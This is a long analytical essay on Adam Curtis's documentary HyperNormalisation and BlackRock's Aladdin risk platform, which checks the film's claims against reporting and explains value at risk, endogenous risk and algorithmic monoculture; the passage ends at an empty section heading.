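# Adam Curtis's "HyperNormalisation" on BlackRock's Aladdin and computerised risk management

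## What the film says about Aladdin

*HyperNormalisation* is a 166-minute documentary by the British filmmaker Adam Curtis, released on BBC iPlayer on 16 October 2016. Curtis has worked for the BBC since the early 1980s and makes his films largely from its archive footage, which he narrates himself. In Dawn's *Have You Been HyperNormalised?*, he says his job is "to make people aware of power". The film argues that over the previous forty years politicians, financiers and technological utopians gave up on the complexity of the real world and built a simpler "fake world" to hold on to power, and that everybody else went along with it because it was reassuring. The title comes from the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who wrote about the last years of the Soviet Union. The historian Todd Scarth explains in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival* that people there lived with what they knew to be a lie because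 they could not imagine an alternative. Curtis thinks the West has reached the same point.

One segment of the film deals with Aladdin, the software that the investment company BlackRock uses to record portfolios, measure their risks and handle trades, and also sells to other institutions. Curtis presents Aladdin as a computer that foresees dangers and moves money to keep the world as it is. He is making a factual claim about the machine, a claim that it produces stability, and a claim about what has happened to politics. Some of these could be true and others false. Aladdin could be as big as Curtis says and make markets less stable, and politicians could have run out of ideas for reasons unrelated to computers.

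BlackRock is an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money, such as that of pension funds and savers. Much of such a firm's risk management is hedging, which means taking a position that offsets a possible loss on another. Someone else takes the opposite side. Suppose a British pension fund owns American shares and worries that the dollar will fall. It can agree today to sell dollars to a bank in six months at a fixed price. If the dollar then drops by a tenth, the shares lose about a tenth of their value in pounds, but the agreement gains roughly as much, which protects the fund. The dollar has still fallen, and the bank now bears the loss unless it has passed it on to someone else.

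### From Ulrich Beck to East Wenatchee

The segment follows a passage on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which surprised Western politicians and experts. Curtis then turns to Ulrich Beck, a left-wing German social theorist. In Curtis's version, Beck saw that politicians now faced a "runaway world", a phrase that The Tyee (2016), a Canadian news site, quotes from the film. Everything in it was so complex and connected that nobody could say where an action would lead. On this view, politicians who cannot foresee the results of a plan should not try to change the world with it. All they can do is anticipate dangers and find ways around them to keep society stable.

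The film then turns from politics to East Wenatchee, a town in Washington State that houses a computer system meant to make the future predictable. The man behind the system, called Aladdin, is Larry Fink, a Wall Street bond trader whose career faltered in the 1980s after his department guessed wrong about interest rates and lost about $100 million. He went on to found BlackRock, which built Aladdin. According to Curtis, Aladdin compares current events with a record of the past fifty years, covering far more than finance, to find correlations that point to a coming disaster, and money is then moved to avoid it.

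Video Highlight's *Hypernormalisation*, an automatic summary of the film, lists its figures for Aladdin: 1.8 million reports a day, 25,000 trades a day, 3,000 potential disasters averted, 25 million lines of code written over two decades, and $15 trillion of assets, or 7% of the world's wealth. The number of disasters averted differs from the other figures because it counts events that didn't happen. The Tyee also gives the $15 trillion and 7% figures.

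The novelist Jonathan Lethem visited Curtis while he was editing this sequence in the summer of 2016, and described the scene that October in *Adam Curtis and the Secret History of Everything* in The New York Times. Curtis had a few archive interviews, an Aladdin advertising reel, his narration, and a 37-second shot of himself driving past the sheds that house the servers. "How do you illustrate something invisible?" he asked. Some of the film's figures probably come from the advertising reel, since they sound like a sales pitch. Viewers can't easily check this because Curtis's films carry no references, which Scarth notes makes his claims hard to follow up. Confirming the figures themselves would require BlackRock's own records.

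### Prozac, ELIZA and a gambler

Curtis stays in East Wenatchee because many people there were taking Prozac. The film presents the antidepressant as a second technology of stability, which steadies people as Aladdin steadies portfolios. Users compare the change in how the world looks to them to putting on glasses for the first time.

The film then turns to a way of reassuring people without drugs. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who reflected his patients' statements back to them. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords, changed words such as "my" to "your", and returned the result as a question, without understanding any of it. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and another user found it a relief to confide in something that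 did not judge. Harrison, reviewing the film for the magazine The Quietus, treats this as one of its key scenes and calls the program "a clever confidence trick".

Curtis concludes that people want to see themselves reflected, and says that the builders of online "intelligent agents" acted on this. These programs collect data on what a person has done, predict what that person will want next and supply it, on the principle that if you like that, you'll love this. Such agents spread into one area of life after another with the same promise of stability in an anxious time. Politics became another part of the system for managing people, and the people it served badly grew resentful.

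ELIZA fits this sequence less well than it seems to, because it made no predictions and kept no history of its users. It rearranged the last thing the user had typed. Aladdin, as Curtis describes it, relies entirely on prediction and history. The agents link the two, since they predict in order to reassure, but the three programs are more alike in mood than in how they work.

Curtis then supplies a counterexample. Around 1990, Donald Trump's casinos in Atlantic City were in financial trouble, and a Japanese gambler named Akio Kashiwagi was winning millions from him. Trump called in Jess Marcum, a former nuclear scientist who had turned to gambling and the analysis of odds. According to *Review of Adam Curtis's new movie 'Hypernormalisation'*, on the website Lowimpact, Marcum devised a game that Kashiwagi could not resist, and Kashiwagi lost $10 million. Someone killed him before he could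 pay. Curtis blames the yakuza, Japan's organised criminals, and attributes the collapse of Trump's empire to the missing money. Marcum's model of how Kashiwagi bet did not account for the risk that someone would kill him.

The story makes a sound point about prediction but is wrong about Trump's finances. His largest casino, the Taj Mahal, filed for bankruptcy in July 1991, before Kashiwagi died in January 1992. Lethem is also more careful than Curtis about who killed Kashiwagi, writing only that some people believe it was the yakuza. One member of a philosophy forum, writing below JJJJS (2016), *New Adam Curtis Documentary*, complained that Curtis replaces the hidden mastermind of ordinary conspiracy theories with "all-knowing supercomputers and infallible algorithms". The Kashiwagi story is the best answer to that complaint, because it shows that Curtis does not think the predictions are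 infallible.

### The argument in steps

Curtis works by juxtaposition and never sets his reasoning out. The segment seems to need something like this:

1. Politicians stopped believing that they could change the world for the better, and took up foreseeing and avoiding dangers.
2. Aladdin does the same for money. It compares the present with fifty years of records and steers investments away from likely disasters.
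3. Those investments are so large a share of the world's wealth that steering them affects the world, and not only the investors.
4. A system that learns from the past can only aim at more of the past.
5. Drugs and software do for individuals what Aladdin does for portfolios.
6. So managers and machines now run society for the sake of stability, and nobody has a picture of a different future.

Step 2 and the size of the investments in step 3 are matters of fact. The conclusion depends mostly on the rest of step 3, which has the least support. An investor who avoids a danger, as the pension fund did, escapes the loss, but the danger may still arrive. To show that this makes the world stable, Curtis needs a reason to think that protecting a great many portfolios also prevents the events that threaten them. It might instead help cause those events, if everyone tries to sell at the same time.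 Step 5 is an analogy that illustrates the conclusion but doesn't make step 3 more likely to be true.

The meaning of "stability" is also unclear. In the first two minutes of the film, Curtis says both that extraordinary events "undermine the stability of our world" and that "nothing ever changes". Taken literally, these claims contradict each other. The natural reading is that events are unstable while the distribution of power and people's idea of what is possible stay the same. On that reading, the managers want stability and offer the feeling of it, but reality keeps intruding, as it did on Trump. Curtis made this point about social media when he told Lethem, "You know you aren't safe, but you feel safe".

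Some people make a stronger claim, that Aladdin itself freezes the world. The nearest source is a profile in The New York Times, which says Curtis believes that Aladdin has become "an enormous unacknowledged force for stasis in an innately dynamic world". The wording is Lethem's, and it describes an effect. In the film's segment, stability is chiefly an aim, which politicians pursue after Beck and the people who built Aladdin pursue for their clients' money. In the same profile, Curtis himself says that BlackRock's computer monitors the past and reworks it "into other patterns, as a hedge against the future". People hedge against things they expect may happen, so a hedge would be a poor way to prevent change. The Kashiwagi story also makes little sense if Curtis thought the predictors had succeeded in preventing it. He should be held first to the claim about aims, since the claim about effects,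 though more interesting, needs another kind of evidence.

### Machines and the past

Curtis often makes the claim in step 4, and he made it before this film. In his 2011 series *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, in narration that The Marginalian (2012) quotes, he says that for people who see themselves as components in a system "it is very difficult to change the world". He says such a system is very good at organising things, including rebellions, but offers no ideas about what comes next. In 2016 he told Lethem that this is because engineers designed the internet around feedback, which promotes stability, just as people who design a bridge don't want it to turn into something else. His example was the Occupy movement of 2011, which used networks to bring people together but then found it had no programme.

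Curtis returned to the point in February 2018 in *Dancing and cibernetics*, an interview for the radio station of the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid. Machines, he says, are brilliant at reading what you did yesterday, noticing that millions of others did the same, and giving you more of it tomorrow. They make you live with "the ghost of your own past", and "what they can't do is imagine a future for you". This is almost exactly his argument about Aladdin, applied to shoppers instead of investors. His 2021 series, *Can't Get You Out of My Head*, included the history of artificial intelligence, and The Nation's *Adam Curtis's Modern Discontents* describes it as his most hopeful film. His change of mood was about people and what they might yet do.

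The remark is a fair description of the recommendation software of 2018, but it is too strong as a general claim about learning from records. In 1854 the physician John Snow plotted cholera deaths on a map of London, traced them to a water pump in Soho, and persuaded the parish to remove its handle. His data were as backward-looking as Aladdin's, but he used them to change something. Whether a system preserves things or changes them depends a good deal on what its owners want from it. Aladdin's clients want to keep their money, which is enough to explain its caution without assuming that machines are conservative by nature.

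### Beck, the free market and the missing vision

The political half of the argument rests on Beck, and Curtis gets him about half right. Beck's best-known book, *Risk Society*, came out in German in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so the idea did not begin as a response to that collapse. Curtis's summary is close to what Beck wrote there about the shift from the positive goal of equality to a negative and defensive politics of risk: people hope less to attain something good than to prevent the worst. But Beck was describing a condition that worried him. He warned that preventing hazards could become an excuse for authoritarian rule. He wanted political change rather than to leave the world as it was, with citizens' groups, courts and dissenting experts fighting over decisions about technology that companies and officials had been making among themselves.

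Curtis casts Beck as the prophet of risk management, but a central argument of *Risk Society* also counts against relying on a computer to predict risk. The book argues that the gravest modern hazards, such as nuclear accidents and ecological damage, escape the calculations that insurers rely on, because the damage has no clear limit in space or time and past experience gives little guide to it. If Beck is right, fifty years of records will fail to predict the dangers that matter most.

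Curtis's claim that politicians stopped trying to change the world is only partly right. His narration says that in America at the end of the twentieth century "everyone in society" turned to "dangers that might be hidden in the future", a generalisation that is easy to refute. Scarth remarks that an undergraduate essay written this way would not go down well. Curtis's own earlier series, *The Power of Nightmares* (2004), also counts against the claim. It follows American neoconservatives who launched wars after the attacks of September 2001, and who had a vision of the future when they set out to remake Iraq. Curtis could answer that they presented those wars as the removal of a threat, and that the series was about politicians who promise to protect the public from nightmares. Politicians went on making large changes, but they increasingly justified them by the dangers they would avert.

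In *HyperDramatisation*, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, argues that treating the ideology of the past forty years as a faith in stable systems and infallible models, as the film does, is a major distortion. The institute says the best argument for free markets is instead that nobody can plan an economy, because the future is unpredictable and "the economy is never in stasis", and that prices are needed because they combine what many separate people know and guess. It adds that progress comes through many small experiments, so the absence of a grand collective vision is no great loss.

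This is a good objection to Curtis's picture of the ideology, but a weaker one to what he says about institutions. A firm that believed the future was knowable would have little use for a risk system, and pension funds look for one because of the unpredictability the institute insists on. Curtis complained to Lethem that people once analysed the world in order to change it, but now "you just monitor it for risk". People who hold the free-market view of knowledge can have that habit too.

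The best argument open to Curtis, which he does not make, could use the institute's own reasoning against it. Prices combine dispersed knowledge only if traders form their own judgements. If the owners of $15 trillion all relied on one computer in Washington State to assess risk, a believer in markets would have as much reason to worry as Curtis does, and perhaps more, because the result would look something like central planning. The argument depends on how far the institutions that use Aladdin let it decide for them.

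The two sides disagree about the value of collective vision, and nothing about Aladdin will settle it. Curtis thinks power is deeply rooted and gives way only to large numbers of people who share an idea of what they want. The journalist Jonathan Cook (2016), in *Adam Curtis*, granted that Curtis makes interesting connections but called him "another manager of perceptions", turning the film's term for political storytelling, "perception management", against him. Curtis criticised himself on different grounds, telling Lethem, "Maybe I'm part of the conservatism that I'm being incredibly rude about," since his films also rework old material into new patterns.

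## What company documents and reporting show about Aladdin

Aladdin began as a ledger of bonds. Henderson and Walker (2020), in *BlackRock’s black box*, a Financial Times report, date it to shortly after the company's founding in 1988 and give its full name as Asset, Liability, Debt and Derivative Investment Network. Early in 1993 an employee, Jody Kochansky, was arriving at 6.30 each morning to compare the day's printed risk report with the previous day's by hand. His team put the figures into a database so that a computer could compare them, as he recalls in Dunn's *Meet Aladdin, the computer “more powerful than traditional politics”* (2018), an interview for the New Statesman. The team knew how risky each bond was, but a separate record held how much of it BlackRock owned, and the risk figures always lagged behind the trading. They joined the two records, which turned the ledger into a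 risk system.

BlackRock then took on outside work. In 1994 General Electric wanted to sell the brokerage Kidder Peabody but didn't know how to price the brokerage's holdings. Kochansky's team modelled the whole portfolio in three sleepless nights, and BlackRock sold it off gradually. BlackRock began offering Aladdin as a product in 2000. During the 2008 financial crisis, the American government used Aladdin to value the holdings of the insurer AIG and the bank Bear Stearns, according to Loomis and Ziegler's Fortune profile *BlackRock* (2014).

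### From a list of holdings to a trade

Aladdin still starts with a list of holdings, then links each one to risk factors. These are variables, such as an interest rate or a share index, that affect the value of many investments at once. The value of a dollar bond in a British pension fund, for example, depends on American interest rates, the borrower's chances of going bust and the exchange rate. BlackRock now advertises 5,000 such factors on its product page, *Navigate risk and performance with precision*.

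The mapping is useful because holdings that look unrelated may depend on the same factor. The Economist gave an example in a December 2013 briefing, which a blog reposted as *BlackRock Inc* (2014). Shares in an Indonesian bank, a European power company's bond and mortgages on Canadian shopping malls seem well diversified, but they might all fall together if credit became hard to get.

One of Aladdin's two main ways of estimating losses is the stress test, in which the user names an event and the system calculates what the portfolio would lose. The Economist's examples were a repeat of the turmoil after Lehman Brothers failed, a cut in the Federal Reserve's bond-buying and a global flu pandemic. A press profile from September 2016, excerpted in OODA Loop's *At BlackRock, a Wall Street Rock Star’s $5 Trillion Comeback*, adds the election of Donald Trump. So BlackRock was advertising a way to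 work out what a Trump victory would do to a portfolio a month before Curtis released his film, in which Trump stands for the reality that the managers cannot predict.

The other way is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer randomly draws thousands of combinations of changes in the risk factors, using past data as a guide to which are likely, and revalues the holdings under each. Kochansky told Dunn that Aladdin did this every night for tens of millions of securities. The results are often summarised as value at risk, the loss that, according to the model, the portfolio has only a small stated chance of exceeding over a stated period.

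The last two steps are more administrative. Aladdin compares the results with the portfolio's limits and alerts someone to any breach. If a manager decides to trade, Aladdin sends the order to the market and records the result, which updates the list of holdings. In 2013 only about a third of outside clients used Aladdin to manage portfolios and process trades. Others bought just the risk analysis.

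### A worked example

Take a pension fund with $100 million of bonds and a duration of seven years. Duration measures how strongly bond prices respond to interest rates: if rates rise by one percentage point, prices fall by roughly the duration in per cent. A stress test for such a rise gives

loss ≈ 7 × 0.01 × $100 million = $7 million.

(The true loss would be slightly smaller, because the sensitivity itself declines as rates rise.)

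For value at risk, suppose that the portfolio's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 2%, average zero and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. One outcome in a hundred then lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

99% monthly value at risk ≈ 2.33 × 0.02 × $100 million ≈ $4.7 million.

The fund should lose more than that in about one month out of a hundred. The figure gives no idea of how much more.

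The $7 million is the loss if interest rates rise by a point, and the calculation doesn't estimate how likely that is. The $4.7 million does depend on probabilities, but they come from the assumptions. On those assumptions, a $7 million loss is a fall of 3.5 standard deviations, which should happen about once in 360 years. If the assumed monthly volatility for the same bonds is raised to 4%, a loss that large should happen about every two years, and the value at risk doubles to $9.3 million.

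The fund's trustees still have to decide what to do. They might sell half the bonds because they consider a $7 million loss too large, which would cut the stressed loss to $3.5 million. Or they might keep every bond, because a rise in interest rates also reduces the present value of the pensions they owe.

### Checking the film's claims

Curtis is right about Larry Fink's $100 million loss. It came in 1986 at the investment bank First Boston, when interest rates fell unexpectedly, and Fink was soon out. Falling rates hurt because homeowners repaid their mortgages early, which made securities backed by those mortgages less valuable. Advisor Perspectives' *Larry Fink Turned Some Bad Trades Into a Billion-Dollar Business* (2023) adds that his department had miscalculated its hedges. Henderson and Walker report that Fink was trying to beat a rival at Salomon Brothers and issued more securities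 than First Boston could sell, which left the bank holding a large stock of them. A better forecast of interest rates would have saved him, and so would a clear view of how much the bank stood to lose if the forecast was wrong, which is what Aladdin provides.

The claim that the machine predicts the future "with certainty" is wrong. Fink told The Economist, "If you believe models are going to be right, you're going to be wrong." BlackRock also warns shareholders that errors in its models or their inputs could hurt its business, in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator. Kochansky goes too far the other way when he tells Dunn that Aladdin "does not predict the future at all". A value at risk for next month is a prediction of a range, and it depends on the past being a fair guide.

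Curtis's claim about fifty years of events is imprecise. Kochansky confirms that the models use historical data, and The Economist's briefing describes a large and carefully checked store of it, but neither gives its age. Some investments did not have fifty years of history in 2016. The modern mortgage-backed security, for example, dates only from 1970. Most of the inputs Kochansky lists are economic, such as Treasury rates, inflation and house prices by zip code, so Curtis exaggerates when he portrays a computer watching the whole of history. He also partly reverses the procedure when he describes Aladdin searching the record and finding the coming disaster, since somebody has to think of the disaster before a stress test can be run.

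Aladdin mostly does not move investments itself, and the claim that it moves the $15 trillion is wrong. Henderson and Walker state that Aladdin does not tell asset managers what to buy or sell. RealClearMarkets' *BlackRock's Edge* (2017) describes the screen on which BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, followed the firm's trading, including which portfolio managers and traders had started each move. But Kochansky says that by the mid-1990s the system could "rebalance" portfolios in more automated ways, adjusting them to offset a risk that a manager had taken on. In those cases the system was helping to carry out a decision, which can be hard to distinguish from making one.

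There is further reason for doubt because most of the money BlackRock manages is invested by a rule that doesn't depend on risk forecasts. According to figures in its *Form 10-K*, about $9.5 trillion of the $14.0 trillion it managed at the end of 2025 was in index funds, which hold whatever is in a published list such as the S&P 500. Loomis and Ziegler point out that the managers of these funds cannot sell shares even in companies they think are bad. If Aladdin predicted a disaster at one of those companies, the funds would still have to hold its shares for as long as it stayed in the index.

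Curtis's figure of $15 trillion is right for 2013, when BlackRock managed $4.1 trillion and Aladdin covered another $11 trillion for other institutions. *The rise of BlackRock*, an editorial The Economist published with the briefing, put the total at around 7% of all the shares, bonds and loans in the world. Curtis loosely called this 7% of the world's wealth, which would also include houses and land. His total was three years old when the film came out, and was probably too low by then.

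The East Wenatchee site is real, and The Economist described 6,000 computers there among the apple orchards. But by 2018 Aladdin occupied three American data centres, and Kochansky told Dunn that each large client had a separate copy, with its own data on separate machines. The description of Aladdin as a single computer is becoming even more outdated. In December 2025 Amazon announced, in *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure*, that clients would be able to run Aladdin on Amazon's servers. The service is due to become generally available to large American clients in the second half of 2026.

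The daily figures are harder to judge. The figure of 25,000 trades a day is plausible, since Goldstein's screen showed some 25,000 orders in the market and 77,000 trades on a quiet day before Thanksgiving in 2017. BlackRock's *2014 Annual Report* displayed similar totals, "20,000+ users" and 47 countries, in large type. This fits the suspicion that Curtis took his numbers from the advertising reel, but doesn't prove it, because the report's numbers are different from his. The 1.8 million reports and 25 million lines of code are plausible but unconfirmed. The claim of 3,000 potential disasters averted should be treated as wrong, because a stress test can show what a disaster would cost a portfolio, but not whether one was coming or whether anyone stopped it. The figure may be a count of tests or warnings.

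### How much money, and whose

The money BlackRock manages for its clients under contract is easily confused with the assets on the Aladdin platform, which include everything Aladdin records and analyses, even investments that other firms manage. The *Form 10-K* figure of $14.0 trillion covers only the money BlackRock manages and explicitly leaves out assets for which it provides only risk management. Almazora (2026) reported in *BlackRock's rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets on ETF and alternatives growth* that this total had grown to $15.3 trillion by the middle of 2026. That is almost the same as the film's figure, which counted all the assets on the platform.

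Henderson and Walker found that BlackRock last disclosed the exact value of assets on Aladdin in February 2017. The company told them that the total didn't reflect how clients used the system, while a former employee said that such large sums had attracted negative attention. They therefore calculated their own total from public documents and first-hand accounts. A more recent figure of about $25 trillion appears in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Aladdin (BlackRock)*, which attributes it to BlackRock.

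| Date | Managed by BlackRock | On the platform | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2013 | $4.1 trillion | $15 trillion | The Economist |
| February 2017 | not given | $20 trillion | Henderson and Walker |
| March 2020 | not given | $21.6 trillion, from a third of the clients | Henderson and Walker |
| December 2025 | $14.0 trillion | about $25 trillion | BlackRock for the first figure, *Aladdin (BlackRock)* for the second |
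| June 2026 | $15.3 trillion | not given | Almazora |

The $25 trillion figure is somewhat doubtful. The same article says the 2013 total of $11 trillion included BlackRock's own money, whereas The Economist reported $11 trillion in addition to that money. The newer figure also looks low if a third of the clients already had $21.6 trillion on Aladdin in 2020, since BlackRock's own assets have grown enormously in the more than five years since then, though the two figures may count different things. If $25 trillion is right and includes everything BlackRock manages, the company's own funds now make up more than half of the platform, compared with about a quarter in 2013. It seems safe to say that the total is well above the film's figure, but the split between BlackRock's own funds and other clients' money is unclear.

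### Private markets and AI

BlackRock has also extended Aladdin to investments that are rarely traded. It bought eFront, a system for private equity, for $1.3 billion in 2019, and Preqin, which sells data on private markets, for about $3.2 billion in March 2025. Bonds still make up most of the positions on the platform, according to the *Form 10-K*.

Private investments are difficult to assess with a system that estimates risk from past prices. A public bond may be priced every day, but a loan to a private company may be revalued only once a quarter, which makes it look steadier than it is. Mannix (2026) reports in *The race to model private market risks* that BlackRock deals with this by mapping private holdings to risk factors, while competitors rely on statistical methods. With a mapping, a private loan's risk can be estimated from the price history of similar public bonds. The estimate's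 accuracy depends on how closely those bonds resemble the loan, and the loan has too few valuations of its own to test that resemblance well.

In 2025 BlackRock described two newer AI features, Aladdin Copilot and eFront Copilot, which are assistants that users address in ordinary language. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, are to follow. Natale (2026), in *BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI*, reported in September that the Aladdin team was working on a semantic layer, a set of shared definitions for data, before rolling out AI for a variety of tasks. Without these definitions, an agent asked for a fund's "exposure" to Japan might count only its Japanese shares and omit its exposure to the yen.

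BlackRock's own investors already have AI agents on Asimov, a research platform separate from Aladdin. Two BlackRock engineers described it in the abstract for *Inside Asimov*, a session at QCon San Francisco in November 2026. Asimov processes about 150,000 documents a week to track 10,000 companies. Its "continuous thesis monitoring" appears to mean watching for news relevant to an investor's reasons for holding an investment. This is closer to the machine Curtis described than anything Aladdin did in 2016, because Asimov searches the world's news without waiting for a person to specify a risk. The engineers present it as a research aid and list access controls and monitoring among its safeguards. They don't say that the agents have authority to trade.

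### Who decides, and who says so

According to these accounts, people still choose what to own and order the trades. Clients also adjust the models to their own views of the market, so they exercise some judgement before the calculation starts. When a portfolio breaches a limit, people decide whether to allow an exception. According to the *Form 10-K*, a manager of a BlackRock cash fund who wants a temporary waiver needs approval from a credit research team that is independent of the managers, and such waivers are infrequent.

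Much of this comes from BlackRock, which Fink runs and where Kochansky and Goldstein worked. The company had a reason to make modest claims in 2013 and 2014, when American regulators were considering whether to label it "systemically important" and supervise it more strictly. It was less modest with customers and shareholders. Its marketing offered Aladdin as a way to "see opportunities", and its *Annual Report 2013* called the platform a "central nervous system". The filing is better evidence than the interviews, because a company can face legal action for misleading its shareholders, but the passage on waivers covers only a small part of the business.

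The Economist questioned half a dozen users, who spoke anonymously, and all of them said that Aladdin supplemented their own risk analysis and did not replace it. The sample is small, and few professional investors would admit that it had replaced their analysis. An investment manager at a fund of more than $500 billion, which had looked at adopting Aladdin, said that when the reports pile up, "you get numb to what it actually means". A manager in that state still places every order, so judging how much of the decision is theirs requires knowing how often managers see a warning and overrule it. Neither BlackRock's executives nor the users gave The Economist a figure for that.

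## What models predict when many institutions rely on one system

In the earlier example, the pension fund's hedge passed the risk of a falling dollar to a bank. In his lecture slides *Financial Risk Forecasting*, the economist Jon Danielsson contrasts a financial hedge with an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. A hedge can affect the price movement it insures against, because whoever takes the other side then has a risk to manage.

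In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) describe a fund manager who has promised savers their money back and buys a put option from an investment bank, which gives the fund the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The bank now loses money if the shares fall, so it protects itself by selling borrowed shares, and it needs to sell more of them as the price drops. Suppose the options cover a million shares, and the bank needs to have sold 300,000 at today's price but 500,000 after a fall. The bank then has to sell another 200,000 shares when the price is already falling. The option protects the fund, but the bank's selling leaves everyone else who owns the shares slightly worse off.

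Curtis's argument depends on widespread protection of this kind making the world more stable. Most models by economists suggest that it can do so for a while, but that it leads to a worse fall later.

### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin define endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates and amplifies. They explain it with the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that swayed so badly on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and in a crowd walking at random these pushes cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed it further. Later tests found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and sharply when ten more joined them. The chance of a thousand people falling into step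 would be close to zero if their steps were independent, but Danielsson and Shin argue that this feedback makes it close to one.

The effect requires people to react to events and their reactions to change what happens next, as in markets. A risk model that estimates probabilities from past prices treats the market like roulette, where bets don't affect the spin, but markets are often closer to poker. The roulette approximation is usually good enough, though not on the rare days that risk systems mainly exist for. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, think it may be adequate on 99.9% of trading days.

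### A hundred investors with one limit

Take 100 investors who each hold $100 million of the same bonds and use the same risk model. As in the earlier example, the bonds' monthly volatility is 2%, which gives each investor a value at risk of about $4.7 million. Suppose that this is also each investor's limit. Bad news arrives and measured volatility doubles to 4%. Every portfolio's value at risk is now twice the limit, so every investor has to sell half:

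100 × $50 million = $5 billion.

The buyers of these bonds have to come from outside the group, and they will want a discount. If each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by 5%, and the model includes this fall in its next estimate of volatility. If that estimate rises to 5%, the limit allows holdings of only $40 million. Each investor still has about $47.5 million, so each sells another $7.5 million, or $750 million in all. This second round of sales happens without any further bad news. Each investor is acting prudently, but their combined sales make the market more dangerous for all of them.

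Suppose half of the investors use a different model, based on a much longer price history, whose estimate of volatility barely changes. Those investors sell nothing, so the first round of sales is $2.5 billion and the price falls by 2.5%. If they also have room under their limits, they can buy some of what the others are selling. But if the second model also doubled its estimate that day, sales would still be $5 billion, even if a different company had written it.

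Investors can also share a model without selling together. If all 100 had started with a value at risk of half their limit, the doubling would have brought them exactly to the limit, and nobody would have had to sell.

### When shared rules calm a market

The amount of slack matters a great deal in the model that Danielsson and colleagues built. Their financial institutions may not let value at risk exceed their own capital, so

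assets ÷ capital = 1 ÷ (value at risk per dollar of assets).

When the institutions have plenty of capital, they can absorb what others want to sell, so prices move less than they would on the news alone. Once losses have used up much of that capital, the institutions have to sell as prices fall, which makes prices move much more. Borrowing speeds this up. A firm with $10 million of its own money behind $100 million of investments loses half its own money if prices drop by 5%, so its limit tightens even if measured volatility stays the same. Otherwise unrelated investments then start to fall together because the same firms are selling all of them.

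Calm markets also help to cause crashes. By the formula above, halving measured volatility doubles the assets a firm may hold with the same capital, which encourages firms to borrow and buy. In simulations using the same sequence of news, prices rose further and then crashed further when the constrained institutions were present than when they were absent. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) reported an earlier simulation in which value-at-risk limits made prices lower on average and more volatile than no limits at all. The later model's results are more favourable to the limits, since their effect depends on how much capital the firms have.

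So a shared risk system could produce something like the stillness Curtis describes, at least in prices, but the models give no reason to expect it to last. They do leave out one important way to stop the spiral, which is to suspend the rules. After the attacks of September 2001, British regulators suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks.

### Can a better algorithm lead to worse decisions?

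Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry about it comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock of that kind.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

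Here is a small example with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator gets the order right half the time and otherwise shuffles the candidates at random. The algorithm does the same but is right 53% of the time. Averaging over which firm goes first gives:

| Rankings used | Average value of the hire |
| --- | --- |
| Both firms use people | 127.1 each |
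| One uses the algorithm, one uses people | 129.5 with the algorithm, 126.2 with people |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 126.5 each |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but once both have switched, both are worse off than when they started. This is because the firm choosing second gets the runner-up from a ranking that has already been used, so a bad ranking makes both hires worse. A second, independent ranking adds new information and could reveal a good candidate that the first ranking placed too low.

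The theorem is that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap, provided that two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either must still be better on average than its second choice. And a firm that hires second must do better when the first firm is less accurate. Not every more accurate algorithm produces the trap. In the example, an algorithm that was right 60% of the time would leave both firms better off than human evaluators would.

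Raghavan's later paper with the philosopher Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is a partly sceptical reply to this literature. Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection, that one algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without whether or not firms share an algorithm, and the next firm can hire the runner-up from the first. They are also not persuaded that monoculture leaves people with too little control over their prospects, since a shared algorithm can still reward effort.

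They take the loss of information more seriously, but give three reasons to think it is limited. Human evaluators and separate algorithms already tend to make similar mistakes. A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. And a single shared algorithm could average many separate estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average did best, separate estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They are unsure whether anyone could build such an average in practice.

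These replies work well for hiring, but they don't carry over well to a market in which everyone is selling. The number of jobs may be fixed, but the quantity of bonds investors must sell grows when they all cross a threshold together. Averaging many risk models into one might give a better estimate of volatility, but everyone could still sell on the same afternoon. The point about profit does carry over, because an investor with spare cash and no binding limit can buy cheaply from those who have to sell.

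Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to be that an algorithm that always picks the option with the best record may never learn that another is better. This is close to Curtis's complaint that machines give people more of their own past. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking the one that had done better so far. When everyone saw the same record, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept separate records. Well-known algorithms avoid this by giving uncertain options a bonus so that they get tried, but users who want the best choice today have little reason to accept these algorithms.

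### A model in which reliance is hard to reverse

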